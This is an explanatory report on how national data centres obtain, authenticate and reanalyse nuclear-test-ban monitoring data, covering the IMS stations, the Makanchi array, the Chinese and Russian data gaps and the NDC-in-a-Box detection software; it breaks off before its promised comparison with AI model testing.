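# How National Data Centres Reanalyse Nuclear Test Monitoring Data, and Whether AI Model Tests Could Be Checked the Same Way

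## What are national data centres, and why does the treaty leave the verdict to states?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits every nuclear explosion, for weapons or any other purpose. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, by 158 votes to 3 with five abstentions, and states began signing two weeks later. By then, states had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, according to the European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. To detect any further tests, the treaty's members maintain a worldwide network of sensors and a data centre in Vienna, and any member can have the data. A national data centre (NDC) is the institution a state names to receive and analyse those data and advise its government on them. It is usually a specialist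 body such as an earthquake institute or a radiation-monitoring agency.

Article I of the treaty, as given in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and sets no lower limit on size. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, is still only a preparatory commission because the treaty is not in force. So far 187 states have signed and 178 have ratified, but the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified. These are the states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the text, and had nuclear power or research reactors in the mid-1990s. India, Pakistan and North Korea are on that list and have never signed, and the US Senate rejected ratification in 1999. Monitoring is already under way, and signatories receive the data. *Allegations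 of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) explains that the procedures for following up a suspicion, above all formal requests for clarification and on-site inspections, are not available until the treaty is in force.

The sensor network is the International Monitoring System (IMS). When complete it will have 337 facilities, of which the CTBTO had certified 307 by February 2026. They use four technologies:

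- Seismic stations record vibrations of the ground. Fifty primary stations send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations send them when Vienna asks, mostly to sharpen the location of an event that the primary stations have already picked up. Many of the best stations are arrays, groups of sensors at one site whose combined records bring out weak signals and show their direction.
- Hydroacoustic stations, 11 of them, pick up sound that has travelled through the oceans. Six use underwater microphones. The other five are seismic stations on islands, where the sound turns into ground vibration at a steep shore.
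- Infrasound stations, 60 in all, measure very low-frequency pressure waves in the air.
- Radionuclide stations, 80 in all, sample the air for radioactive particles, and some of them also for radioactive noble gases. Sixteen laboratories support them.

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data can show when and where an event happened and suggest that it was an explosion, but they cannot reliably show that the explosion was nuclear. Radioactive debris can, but it may take days or weeks to drift to a station. Detecting it also does not show where it was released, so analysts have to trace the winds backwards to find where it could have come from.

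### Stations record, Vienna lists, states judge

The states that host IMS stations own and operate them. Each station digitally signs its data to guard against tampering and sends them to the International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO's processing office. The IDC stores the data and forwards them to any state with an account.

IDC software first searches each station's data separately for signals, called arrivals, and records the time, direction and size of each. It then does the harder job of working out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the software issues three automatic event lists, without human review, one, four and six hours after an event. SEL1 uses the primary seismic and the hydroacoustic stations, SEL2 adds auxiliary seismic and infrasound data, and SEL3 adds any data received since. Analysts then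 correct and add to these results, and within two days of the event they publish the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB), which gives a time, place, depth and magnitude for each event.

The IDC also screens the reviewed events, setting aside those that look like earthquakes or other phenomena that are clearly not nuclear. In *Putting the CTBT into practice*, Coxhead and Jepsen (2009) describe criteria set so that a nuclear explosion is very unlikely to be screened out. (Jepsen led the expert group on screening for ten years.) They estimate that around 100 events a day may need a closer look. Many natural events each day have magnitudes typical of a small nuclear test, so Coxhead and Jepsen consider identifying events a greater daily difficulty than detecting them.

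The NDC takes over from the IDC at this point. Each government decides how much work its NDC does. The NDC may just read the IDC's bulletins, or it may examine the particular events that worry its ministers, or process all the raw data itself with a system comparable to the IDC's. The treaty requires every party to have a National Authority as a point of contact, but it does not require an NDC. The CTBTO encourages states to set one up and trains the staff.

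Norway has one of the more ambitious NDCs, NORSAR, a seismological institute near Oslo that grew out of a 1968 agreement with the United States to record Soviet tests. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, an insiders' history by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, says that when the Norwegian parliament approved ratification in 1999, it wanted the country to act as if the treaty were already in force. NORSAR therefore keeps staff on duty around the clock. It has sent the foreign ministry its own assessments of the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests, with details that the CTBTO's staff have no mandate to give to member states.

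The test ban differs from other arms control agreements in who analyses the data. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, and the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention both make their own technical assessments and report to states on compliance. Under the test ban, according to Coxhead and Jepsen, the NDCs do that analysis instead.

### What the treaty obliges the data centre to do

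Article IV and Part I of the Protocol give parties generous access to data. The IDC must make all data, "both raw and processed", available to all parties and give them equal and timely access to everything in its archive. It must also give any party that asks the techniques it uses to process and analyse the data. This duty matters because a state with the recordings but no software could check very little, and it is the natural legal basis for NDC-in-a-Box, the free software suite that the IDC gives to national centres.

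Paragraph 18 of Part I requires the IDC to apply automatic processing and human analysis to the raw data and to produce its standard lists and bulletins, free of charge, for everyone. These products are to be "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which remain the responsibility of the states. The same paragraph still requires the IDC to screen events and give each one a number showing how far it meets the screening criteria. The IDC may therefore publish a measurement that bears directly on whether an event looks natural, but it may not declare the event a nuclear test.

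A state can ask for more than the standard products. Under paragraph 19, the IDC must carry out special studies to improve its estimates for an event if a state or the organisation requests them. For three further services, the IDC does the work, but the result legally counts as the requesting state's own product.

| Protocol, Part I | What the state brings | What the IDC does | Who gets the result |
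| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph 20(c) | A specific event, and any relevant data of its own | Gives expert analysis to help identify the source | All parties |
| Paragraph 21 | Its own screening criteria | Applies them automatically to the standard products | The requesting state |
| Paragraph 22(b) | Its own algorithms or software | Installs and runs them in Vienna to compute new parameters | The requesting state, as its own product |

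The ownership rule is what lets the IDC help a weaker state identify a suspicious event without pronouncing on the event itself.

Paragraph 22(b) covers only parameters that are absent from the IDC's operational manual. Location is already a standard parameter, so a state that distrusted how the IDC computes it could not use this clause to have the IDC run a rival method. The state would have to run that method itself. Paragraph 22(c) is meant for that case, and requires the IDC to help states develop the ability to receive, process and analyse IMS data at a national data centre.

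Article IV, paragraph 5, also allows a state to supplement IMS data with information from "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a country's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. The state must gather this information consistently with international law.

### How the negotiators came to this

The design dates from twenty years before the treaty. In 1973, after another inconclusive meeting of seismologists in Geneva, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would not make progress and that the experts needed a standing group with a mandate from governments. The disarmament conference set up such a body, the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), in July 1976 (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*). The group separated data into two levels. Level I was a few measurements per signal, such as its time and amplitude, short enough to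 send by telex. Level II was the full recording, which was thousands of times larger and which states would request only for events of special interest.

Three worldwide trials followed. The first, in 1984, used only Level I data. The second, in 1991, used both levels. It is the most interesting of the three here because it had four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, rather than a single international one. They processed the incoming data in parallel, so neither superpower had to depend on a bulletin made by the other.

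The group reported its preliminary results to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Thirty-four countries contributed data from 60 stations for 42 consecutive days. Their national centres, with more than 100 staff between them, picked out signals and sent about 65,000 detections and more than 80,000 stretches of recording to the four international centres. The four exchanged draft event lists every day to reconcile their analyses. All four had reported about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins, at least three had reported 60 per cent, and only one or two had reported the rest.

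These figures reflect more than disagreement between experts. About a fifth of the detections arrived after the deadline, and some centres had software trouble or too few staff, so the four may not always have worked from identical inputs. Half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts and other tiny events, the kind analysts are most likely to disagree about. More than half of all detections could not be matched to any event. Still, the centres shared procedures and could compare notes daily, and the group itself said that the reason their results "were not essentially identical" should be investigated. The trial showed that compiling a list of seismic events involves a good deal of human and procedural choice, even before anyone asks whether one of the events was a nuclear explosion.

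In their 1991 report, the experts called identifying the sources of events crucial for states "in their national monitoring of compliance", but they had not yet addressed it. Fifteen years of international work had gone into detecting and locating events, and the experts already thought of deciding what an event was as something each government did itself.

For the third trial, which ran from January 1995 to February 2000, the group gave up on several centres and built one prototype in Arlington, Virginia. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre's reviewed bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events. Treaty negotiations had begun in January 1994, and when members of the group presented the plan that March, the negotiators saw that they could adopt the design almost unchanged and save a great deal of money. The prototype's software later moved to Vienna in a series of releases that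 ended in early 2002. Using a single centre removed the cross-check that four parallel centres had provided, so only the states were left to process the data a second time. Some of them may have had an additional reason to do so, because ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had developed the prototype.

Ringdal and Mykkeltveit were both in Geneva for the technical talks. Ringdal and colleagues write that a key question of the negotiations was how far the single centre, the IDC, should go in interpreting what it found. They say delegations made clear early on that member states should make the final assessment, and that the centre should supply user-friendly products to make national interpretation easier. They do not name the delegations on either side. Agreement on the principle did not settle the details. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996),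 written during the talks, lists six issues outstanding that spring, including the level of information and analysis the IDC should provide to states. The vague language on screening in the final text seems to reflect that disagreement.

For most of the negotiation, Sweden, supported by Egypt and Brazil, wanted to entrust the whole treaty to the IAEA, which sought the role and submitted four papers making its case. The United States and China strongly opposed the idea. By early 1996 the United States seemed ready to change its position, but too few other states agreed, and Sweden and Egypt withdrew the proposal in February. The recorded arguments were mostly about cost, expertise and administration, so the outcome can't easily be read as a decision on who should judge compliance. But it gave the test ban its own organisation, without the IAEA's practice of reporting on whether states comply.

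No source sets out the negotiators' reasons in one place, but the treaty's structure suggests two. One is that the IDC does not have all the evidence. Its standard products use IMS data, and the negotiators had considered a dedicated satellite system but were put off by the price. Several governments had their own satellites and seismic networks, and they were unlikely to accept a final ruling from a body that lacked their data, or to share all of that data with it. The other reason is that governments tend to keep control of accusations that can have serious consequences. Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test can ask for an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve. Sanctions through the United Nations may follow.

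An equal right to judge is worth little to a state that cannot do the analysis. Ringdal and colleagues raise this objection, warning that developing countries may lack the expertise to assess an event or to make a convincing case to the Council for an inspection. Coxhead and Jepsen see both a problem and an opportunity. They propose that NDCs routinely study ambiguous events together, so that a serious concern does not seem to arise without warning. The treaty has no explicit mechanism for such cooperation.

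Another drawback is that nobody can settle a dispute. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having carried out a nuclear test in June 2020, and China denied it. The head of the CTBTO reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and said the data alone did not allow a confident assessment of their cause. Even with much better evidence, he would have had to leave the judgement to states, as Osugi notes with reference to paragraph 18. Coxhead and Jepsen had expected milder disputes, because several stations in different countries would normally record any event of concern, so states would at least agree that it had happened. That expectation is reasonable for larger explosions, but less so for events near the network's detection limit.

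### Three ways to check a result

States have both the right to judge and the data to do so. They can check Vienna's result in three different ways, which catch different kinds of error.

A *rerun* means processing the same data with the same software and settings to see whether the result is the same. Suppose SEL3 contains a small event under the Hindu Kush. An NDC fetches the recordings that the IDC's software used, runs the same version with the same settings, and compares the arrivals and location with the published ones. A match is good evidence that the list follows from the recordings and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show that the location is right, because a mistake in the software's assumptions about how fast seismic waves travel would affect both runs identically. A rerun also works only for the automatic lists, because the REB contains analysts' decisions, which the software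 can't reproduce.

A *reanalysis* means analysing the same data with one's own methods and judgement. NORSAR reanalysed the disputed events of June 2020 and found that only one seismic station, in Kazakhstan, had detected them, which left their exact location uncertain. It found no features specific to explosions in the signals and could not rule out small earthquakes. A reanalysis can reveal that a result depends on one analyst's choices or one program's assumptions, and it can address questions that the IDC does not, such as the yield of a possible explosion. It cannot make up for recordings that are faulty or too few.

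An *outside-data check* means testing a result against data that the international body did not use. The evaluation plan for the 1991 trial included comparing the four centres' locations and magnitudes with those of established earthquake agencies that use other stations, such as the National Earthquake Information Center in the United States. The experts had reason to check, because many of the larger earthquakes in the trial's bulletins were scattered away from the known boundaries of the tectonic plates. An outside-data check can reveal errors that reruns and reanalyses miss, because it does not rely on the same sensors, but it requires someone willing to share data. For almost three decades NORSAR exchanged seismic data with a Russian institute at Apatity, on the Kola peninsula, and their combined bulletins gave a more precise picture of Arctic earthquakes than either side's observations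 alone. In 2020 Russia prohibited the transfer of such recordings to foreign organisations, and the data from Apatity stopped that September.

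## How does raw sensor data reach a state?

A state needs the recordings before it can repeat or question the analysis done in Vienna. This section follows recordings from the seismic station at Makanchi, in eastern Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union opened a station there in 1970 to record its own nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, a few hundred kilometres away, and Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center took it over in 1994. According to the CTBTO's *PS23, Makanchi, Kazakhstan*, the station moved 25 kilometres east in 1998 and joined the IMS in January 2002 as primary station PS23. Kazakhstan and AFTAC, the US Air Force's nuclear monitoring agency, built the present array. The site is far from towns and traffic, so the ground is unusually quiet, which helps explain how the station picked up the disputed signals of June 2020.

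### From the borehole to Vienna

The Kazakhstan National Data Centre's *Makanchi seismic array (MKAR, PS23)* describes ten sites in two circles around a central point. The outer circle has a radius of about two kilometres. At nine sites, a seismometer at the bottom of a borehole about 30 metres deep measures vertical motion. At the tenth, an instrument 61 metres down measures motion in three directions.

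When the ground moves, each instrument produces a varying voltage. A digitiser measures the voltage 40 times a second, writes each measurement as a 24-bit number and takes the time from GPS satellites. Half a minute of recording from all twelve channels comes to 14,400 numbers, or about 43 kilobytes, and a full day to about 124 megabytes before compression. The timing has to be precise because analysts work out a wave's direction by comparing its arrival times at the ten sites. A wave travelling at eight kilometres a second crosses the array in only about half a second, or 20 samples.

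The station then has to pack and sign the numbers, a process *The IMS Infrasound Network* (Marty, 2019) describes for infrasound arrays. At each sensor, the digitiser puts a short stretch of data into a packet called a subframe, adds the time and signs it digitally. A computer at the station's central recording facility combines the subframes from all the sensors into a larger packet, called a frame, and signs that too. An infrasound frame usually holds 20 seconds of data. CD-1.1, the current format for sending this data continuously, comes from the Group of Scientific Experts.

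Makanchi's central facility, about 25 kilometres from the array, merges the incoming streams into one and sends it by satellite to Vienna and to Kazakhstan's national data centre in Almaty.

The link to Vienna is part of the Global Communications Infrastructure, which the CTBTO runs for this purpose. A dish at the station transmits the data to a commercial satellite, which relays them to a hub on the ground, and land lines carry them to the IDC. The CTBTO requires the network to deliver data within seconds and each link to work between 99.5 and 99.95 per cent of the time, depending on the technology. At 99.5 per cent, a link can be down for nearly two days a year. Marty reports that the IDC's draft manual requires infrasound data to arrive within five minutes. If a link fails, the station or its national centre must be able to store at least seven days of infrasound data and send them later.

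The half minute of data from Makanchi goes into an archive in Vienna that covers more than two decades. The national centres receive the data either from the archive or directly. More than 30 gigabytes a day pass through the system, counting both what the stations send to Vienna and what Vienna sends to states.

The United States doesn't have to wait for any of this to get Makanchi's data, because Almaty also sends it in real time to the US national data centre in Florida. Both copies come from the same seismometers, so comparing them can't reveal a fault in the instruments. But if the copy from Vienna differed, the Americans would know that the data had changed along the way.

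### A radionuclide spectrum

Radionuclide data are far smaller and arrive more slowly. A station draws air through a filter to catch particles, and a detector then counts how many gamma rays come from the filter at each energy. The energies of the peaks in the resulting spectrum show which radioactive isotopes are present. Sampling, measuring, sending and automatic processing take at least two days, according to the CTBTO. An analyst's reviewed report follows within about three days of the sample's collection.

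To redo that analysis, a national centre needs several spectra. The IDC's *Formats and Protocols for Messages* (1999), which explains how to request data from the IDC, has separate request lines for the sample, the calibration, the detector's background, a blank and the quality-control measurement. The analyst uses the calibration to convert the detector's output into energies and amounts of radioactivity, and subtracts the background to avoid mistaking radiation from the detector's surroundings for radioactivity in the air. A state that obtained only the sample spectrum would have to trust the IDC for the rest.

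### Who gets an account

Until the treaty is in force, access to the data depends on rules the signatories have agreed, starting with the CTBTO's *Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998).

Each signatory has one secure account, which named people use. Analysts can't register themselves, even if they work at the national data centre. According to the CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*, the state's permanent mission (its diplomatic office to the organisation) or its principal point of contact must submit an official designation form for each user. Experts who also want access to the system delegates use to exchange documents must be nominated by *note verbale*, a formal diplomatic note.

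According to the CTBTO, each state could designate up to six institutions and 28 users in about 2013. More than 1,500 people in around 130 countries had access, which suggests that about 50 of the 183 member states at the time had no users. A state with users may still lack a centre that can do much with the data.

### Choosing a channel

The IDC offers several kinds of data delivery. A centre that watches for events around the clock needs a different kind from one that looks up an event after reading about it in a bulletin.

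| Channel | How it works | When a centre would use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous forwarding | The IDC passes on the stations' data as they come in | To run its own detection software day and night |
| Subscription | The centre places a standing order, and the IDC sends each new item | To receive bulletins or chosen data regularly |
| Message request | The centre names a station, a type of data and a time span, and a program in Vienna replies | To study a past event, or to get radionuclide spectra |
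| SeedLink | The centre's software receives a live stream in a protocol common in earthquake seismology | To add IMS stations to an existing earthquake network |
| FDSN web service | The centre's software fetches a chosen time span through a web address | To cut out recordings of many events with a short script |
| Secure web portal | A person browses and downloads through web pages | To look something up occasionally |

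Message requests are the oldest of the on-demand methods. Suppose an analyst wants five minutes of recording from Makanchi around the time of a small event. She sends a short text in the IDC's format that gives the station, the channels and the start and end times. She should also ask for the instrument response, which she needs to convert the digitiser's numbers into ground motion. She can use the same format to request bulletins, single events, detected arrivals and station outages, so she can check whether a station that recorded nothing was working at the time. The Verification Data Messaging System, which the CTBTO makes available to designated "principal users", now handles these requests.

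Keda, Graham and Villagrán (2025), in *IDC Software for NDCs, Status and Future*, date the SeedLink service to January 2021 and the FDSN service to December 2023, two decades after the IDC started operating. (FDSN is the international federation of digital seismograph networks, which sets standards for exchanging earthquake data.) These services matter most to smaller countries, because an earthquake institute that already uses SeedLink can display Makanchi's data without learning test-ban monitoring formats. For radionuclides, the web tool RNToolkit has let users access the IDC's detection results since March 2021.

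### What a digital signature can show

The recordings pass through radio links, satellites, rented lines and several computers, some of them in countries that may have an interest in the result. A signature lets the recipient check that nobody altered the data on the way.

The digitiser first computes a hash, a short number that would almost certainly change if even one sample in the packet changed. It then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only this device holds. The *CD1.1 User Manual* from Güralp Systems, which makes seismic instruments, describes a model that keeps the private key in separate hardware. The recipient computes the hash again and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. If the check succeeds, the packet is exactly what the device signed.

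Public keys suit a treaty with many members because every state can check the data but only the station can sign them. If the station and the recipients all shared one secret key, any state that could check the data could also forge them. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommended public keys for multilateral monitoring and advised authenticating data at all critical stations.

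The recipient must also know that the public key belongs to Makanchi. The CTBTO's key infrastructure provides certificates that tie a public key to a particular device. Each host state nominates operators who generate the keys, request the certificates and install them at the station. The CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announces a three-day course on these tasks for April 2026.

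A national centre can check a station's signature itself only if it receives the original signed packets. SeedLink and FDSN services normally deliver recordings in a different format, and repackaging changes the bytes, so the signature no longer matches. A centre that uses only these services relies on the International Data Centre in Vienna to have checked the signatures.

It is not entirely clear how consistently Vienna does so. Marty, who worked at the CTBTO, wrote that all infrasound stations could sign their data, although the digitisers at a few of them could not. But the organisation was still working out its procedures for data security. Officially, only authenticated data count towards the 98 per cent availability required of a station each year. Because the procedures were unfinished, the official availability figure didn't reflect the real state of the network, and the IDC also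 computed a figure that ignored authentication. This was the situation for infrasound in the late 2010s, and it may have improved since.

A signature protects data only after the digitiser has signed it. In 2016, a software fault in GPS receivers made the clocks of two digitiser models drift, and data with the wrong time could still have carried valid signatures. The fault affected only some infrasound stations because the CTBTO deliberately keeps at least four digitiser models in that network.

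Calibration is a larger gap. Infrasound sensors are supposed to stay within five per cent of their reference sensitivity, but Marty says that until May 2015 nobody had measured the response of the complete systems at the stations. Operators assumed that the systems behaved as theory predicted. That month the CTBTO installed a reference sensor beside each working sensor at a station in Germany and compared their data. The IDC can also apply this method to stored data to find out whether a sensor was working properly before and after a particular event, which is useful in disputes. Most infrasound stations still lacked the equipment when Marty wrote.

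A host could also interfere with the sensor directly. If someone ran heavy machinery next to a borehole to hide a weak signal, the digitiser would record and sign the noise like any other data. Stations have anti-tampering devices that put a warning in the data when, for example, someone opens a vault, but these might not react to a disturbance outside. Coxhead and Jepsen point out that many stations also overlap in coverage, so hiding an event would mean interfering with several at once. This helps little if the event is so small that only one station detects it.

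### Passing the data on

The CTBTO often says that the data belong to the member states, and states may use them for purposes other than verification, such as tsunami warnings. A country that hosts a station can also share that station's recordings separately, as Kazakhstan does with the United States.

Researchers outside the designated institutions must use the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC), which has given access under free contracts since 2011. According to the CTBTO's *vDec*, these contracts are generally for organisations rather than individuals. The organisation describes its project, and if the CTBTO approves it, everyone taking part signs a confidentiality contract. At most three people may request data, and they must state their nationality. They receive only the recordings the project needs, for a limited area and period. Participants may publish their findings, but they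 may not publish the raw data or pass it to anyone else.

The policy behind these contracts, the CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), also bars researchers from receiving the IDC bulletins that include event screening, which are the most relevant to whether an event might be a nuclear test. Researchers must send the CTBTO an advance copy of anything they intend to publish or present, and the CTBTO then has five working days to object. The policy limits that review to whether the text keeps to scientific results.

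These rules make it hard for outsiders to check published work. A seismologist who doubts a paper based on IMS data can't get the recordings from its authors and would have to apply for her own contract. Recordings from stations outside the IMS may be easier to get. The Kazakhstan National Data Centre's *Observation network of the Institute of Geophysical Researches, ME RK* lists another station at Makanchi in the network of IRIS, a US research consortium known for making its recordings public.

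### When a host stops sending

Stations fail often enough that a gap in the data is not suspicious in itself. According to Marty, availability across the infrasound network rose from about 83 per cent in 2007 to almost 98 per cent in 2014, then fell to 95 per cent. Power supply problems caused half of all downtime, and the CTBTO also lists rodents chewing through cables among the causes. But host countries run the stations, and twice around 2019 a gap became a political issue.

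China began sending data from its main stations in January 2014, after a visit by the head of the CTBTO, Lassina Zerbo. The data stopped in 2018 and resumed in August 2019. In its April 2020 compliance report, the US State Department accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data", as quoted in The Diplomat's *What's Behind US Concerns About Possible Chinese Nuclear Testing* (2020). The department cited this, along with digging and other activity at the Lop Nur test site, as a reason to doubt that China was refraining from all nuclear explosions. China's foreign ministry called the US allegations groundless.

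A CTBTO spokeswoman gave a more ordinary explanation in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*. She said the stations stopped transmitting after they had completed testing and certification, while the CTBTO and the Chinese operators negotiated contracts for running them. All five certified stations resumed when the two sides agreed in August 2019, she said, and there had been virtually no interruption since that September. The State Department's fuller report, which The Washington Times (2020) quoted in June 2020, acknowledged that there were "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* notes that a later compliance report left out the complaint.

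A contract dispute left other states without Chinese data for more than a year, but it is hard to call this blocking in the sense of hiding a particular event. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, cited the complaint in February 2026 as background to the US accusation about June 2020. The Chinese stations had been sending data again for ten months by June 2020, so the earlier gap can't account for any lack of data on the day in question.

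The Russian case looks worse. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. US-based experts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later the two radionuclide stations closest to the site stopped transmitting, and others followed. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of Russia's seven stations were sending data by 13 August. Zerbo posted a simulation of the plume, and Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reported that the nearest stations had stopped transmitting just before any particles were likely to reach them. The isotopes in those particles might have helped other governments work out what kind of engine had exploded.

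Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". The Kremlin's spokesman said he was confident the responsible agencies had done their job properly. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said instead that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business.

*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute in California. He found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently stop sending data within days of each other, and even less likely that they would do so just after a nearby radiological accident. This is good evidence against five separate breakdowns, but a single fault in something the stations shared could still explain the outage, since hosts are allowed to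 route several stations through one national hub. The official explanation is therefore possible, but the timing makes a deliberate shutdown seem more likely to me than a network fault.

 

By 20 August two of the stations, Peleduy and Bilibino, were transmitting again, including the data they had stored in the meantime. Zerbo praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators. Late data are still useful to a national centre, because a delay doesn't weaken the signature if the station signed the measurements when it made them. But Vienna and the other states had to wait for measurements that Russia could read at once.

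Ryabkov's claim that transmission is voluntary also has some basis while the treaty is not in force. For instance, the requirement that an infrasound station deliver 98 per cent of its data will apply strictly only after entry into force. Until then, the CTBTO can press a host state to restore a station that has stopped sending data, but it has little means to compel the state to do so.

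## What is in NDC-in-a-Box, and what does each part do?

Most of the time, the recordings from Makanchi contain only background noise. A national centre needs software to pick out the signals, match them with signals from other stations, and work out where the source was and how strong it was. NDC-in-a-Box does this for seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data. It also has tools for analysing radionuclide spectra and tracing air back to where it came from. The suite is free, but Poplavskiy, Perez and colleagues note in *The NDC-in-a-Box Waveform Data Processing Tools* that only people designated by member states may use it.

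### From borrowed software to version 7.2

In 1999, participants at a workshop in Hannover concluded that states would need software to help evaluate the monitoring system, and those at a second workshop, in Vienna, discussed giving states the IDC's own programs. But copyright restrictions applied to the next two releases of those programs, according to Keda and colleagues. At a workshop in Edinburgh in May 2000, the IDC proposed another program, Geotool, and the national centres accepted it. Thirty centres tested it, and regular releases of NDC-in-a-Box began around 2002.

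Geotool, the first tool that states received for checking Vienna's results, came from the same agency as the system they were checking. ARPA, the Pentagon agency that developed the prototype data centre, paid for Geotool in the early 1990s as part of its research on nuclear monitoring. *Further Development of the Geotool Seismic Analysis System* (Coyne and Henson, 1995) describes two more years of work on it for a US Air Force laboratory.

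The early suite could not process live data from IMS stations together with data from other networks. In 2013 the CTBTO began work on an extended version with money from the European Union. This version added SeisComP, a package for monitoring earthquakes in real time, and a set of French tools for infrasound (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2015, *An integrated data acquisition, processing and analysis platform for NDCs*). Ten national centres volunteered to test it before a wider release planned for 2016.

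GFZ, the German geosciences research centre in Potsdam, had built that generation of SeisComP for Indonesia's tsunami warning system after the 2004 disaster. In GFZ's *Detecting Atomic Explosions with Seismology*, its scientist Winfried Hanka suggests that the CTBTO chose SeisComP because many national centres, which are also their country's earthquake service, already used it and must have argued against learning a second package.

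The current release, version 7.2, dates from February 2025 and runs on Rocky Linux, a free operating system. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, describes version 7.3 as upcoming. Between releases, the CTBTO sends out monthly updates to the station and processing settings, so two centres with the same version can get different results if one has skipped an update. CTBTO's *2026 NDC Workshop* (2026) announces a workshop in Montevideo from 7 to 11 December 2026, where states can next discuss the IDC's products and services together.

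### Finding a signal in the noise

SeisComP receives the data, stores them and runs the automatic processing, which begins by detecting signals that arrive at a station. Keda and colleagues list the module scDFX as the suite's detector. SeisComP's standard detector, described in detail in SeisComP's *scautopick*, uses the same basic method as the IDC's software for seismic data.

The program first filters the recording to keep only vibrations between 0.7 and 2 cycles a second, a range in which waves from distant events often stand out from the noise. It then compares the average size of the last few samples with the average over a longer period:

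R = STA / LTA

STA is the short-term average and LTA is the long-term average. Their default windows are 2 seconds and 80 seconds, according to gempa's *Filter grammar*. At Makanchi's rate of 40 samples a second, those windows contain 80 and 3,200 samples. The program records an arrival when R reaches 3, then records no more from that station until R has fallen to 1.5, so that one long signal is not recorded as several arrivals.

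Suppose the noise has an average size of 10 units and a wave arrives with an average size of 50. The long-term average stays at 10, since the long window covers the time just before the short one. After half a second, a quarter of the short window contains the wave, so the short-term average is 20 and R is 2. After one second, the short-term average is 30, so R reaches 3 and the program triggers.

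The trigger in this example comes one second after the wave arrives. SeisComP corrects for such delays by moving every arrival time 0.8 seconds earlier, which would leave this one 0.2 seconds late. The right correction depends on the signal, because a stronger wave triggers sooner. A centre can add a second program that analyses the recording around each trigger more closely and sets a more accurate time.

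The threshold of 3 is a compromise. A lower threshold would pick up weaker signals, but also more noise from passing lorries and gusts of wind, which the later stages would have to sort out.

### Why ten sensors are better than one

A wave no larger than the noise would not trigger this detector at a single sensor. At an array, the software can add the recordings together first. It can't simply add them as they stand, because the wave reaches the sensors at slightly different times, up to half a second apart at Makanchi. The software shifts each recording to cancel these delays and then takes the average, which seismologists call a beam. Rost and Thomas (2002), in *Array Seismology*, give the formula:

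b(t) = (1/M) Σ xᵢ(t + rᵢ·u)

Here M is the number of sensors, xᵢ is the recording from sensor i, rᵢ is that sensor's position relative to the centre, and u is the wave's horizontal slowness, a vector that gives its direction of travel and the time it takes to travel a kilometre. After the shift the wave is the same in every recording, so averaging leaves its size unchanged. The noise differs from sensor to sensor and partly cancels, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of √M. This factor is 4 for an array of 16 sensors and about 3.2 for Makanchi, which has ten.

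This is enough to make a hidden signal visible. If the wave is as large as the noise, R at a single sensor rises only to about 1.4, because the two partly cancel when they add. On a beam from 16 sensors it reaches about 4.1, and on Makanchi's beam it would be about 3.3, just above the threshold.

These ideal figures assume that the wave looks identical at every sensor and that the noise at each sensor is unrelated, but an array can't fully satisfy both conditions. Sensors that are close together share some of the noise, while the rock beneath widely spaced sensors distorts the wave differently at each site. Rost and Thomas also note that a beam works only for one direction and slowness, and that wrong values weaken and distort the signal. Since nobody knows where the next event will be, detection software has to form many beams and test each one.

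The best-fitting beam also shows roughly where the wave came from. Its direction points back towards the source, and its slowness indicates the distance, because waves from far away arrive more steeply and so cross the array faster. A single ordinary station gives much weaker information about direction and distance. SeisComP was developed around networks of single stations, and Hanka says arrays need special software modules.

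### Which arrivals belong together?

On a normal day the centre now has thousands of arrivals from stations around the world, many of them noise. It has to group the arrivals that came from the same event. The suite offers two programs for this, scautoloc and NET-VISA.

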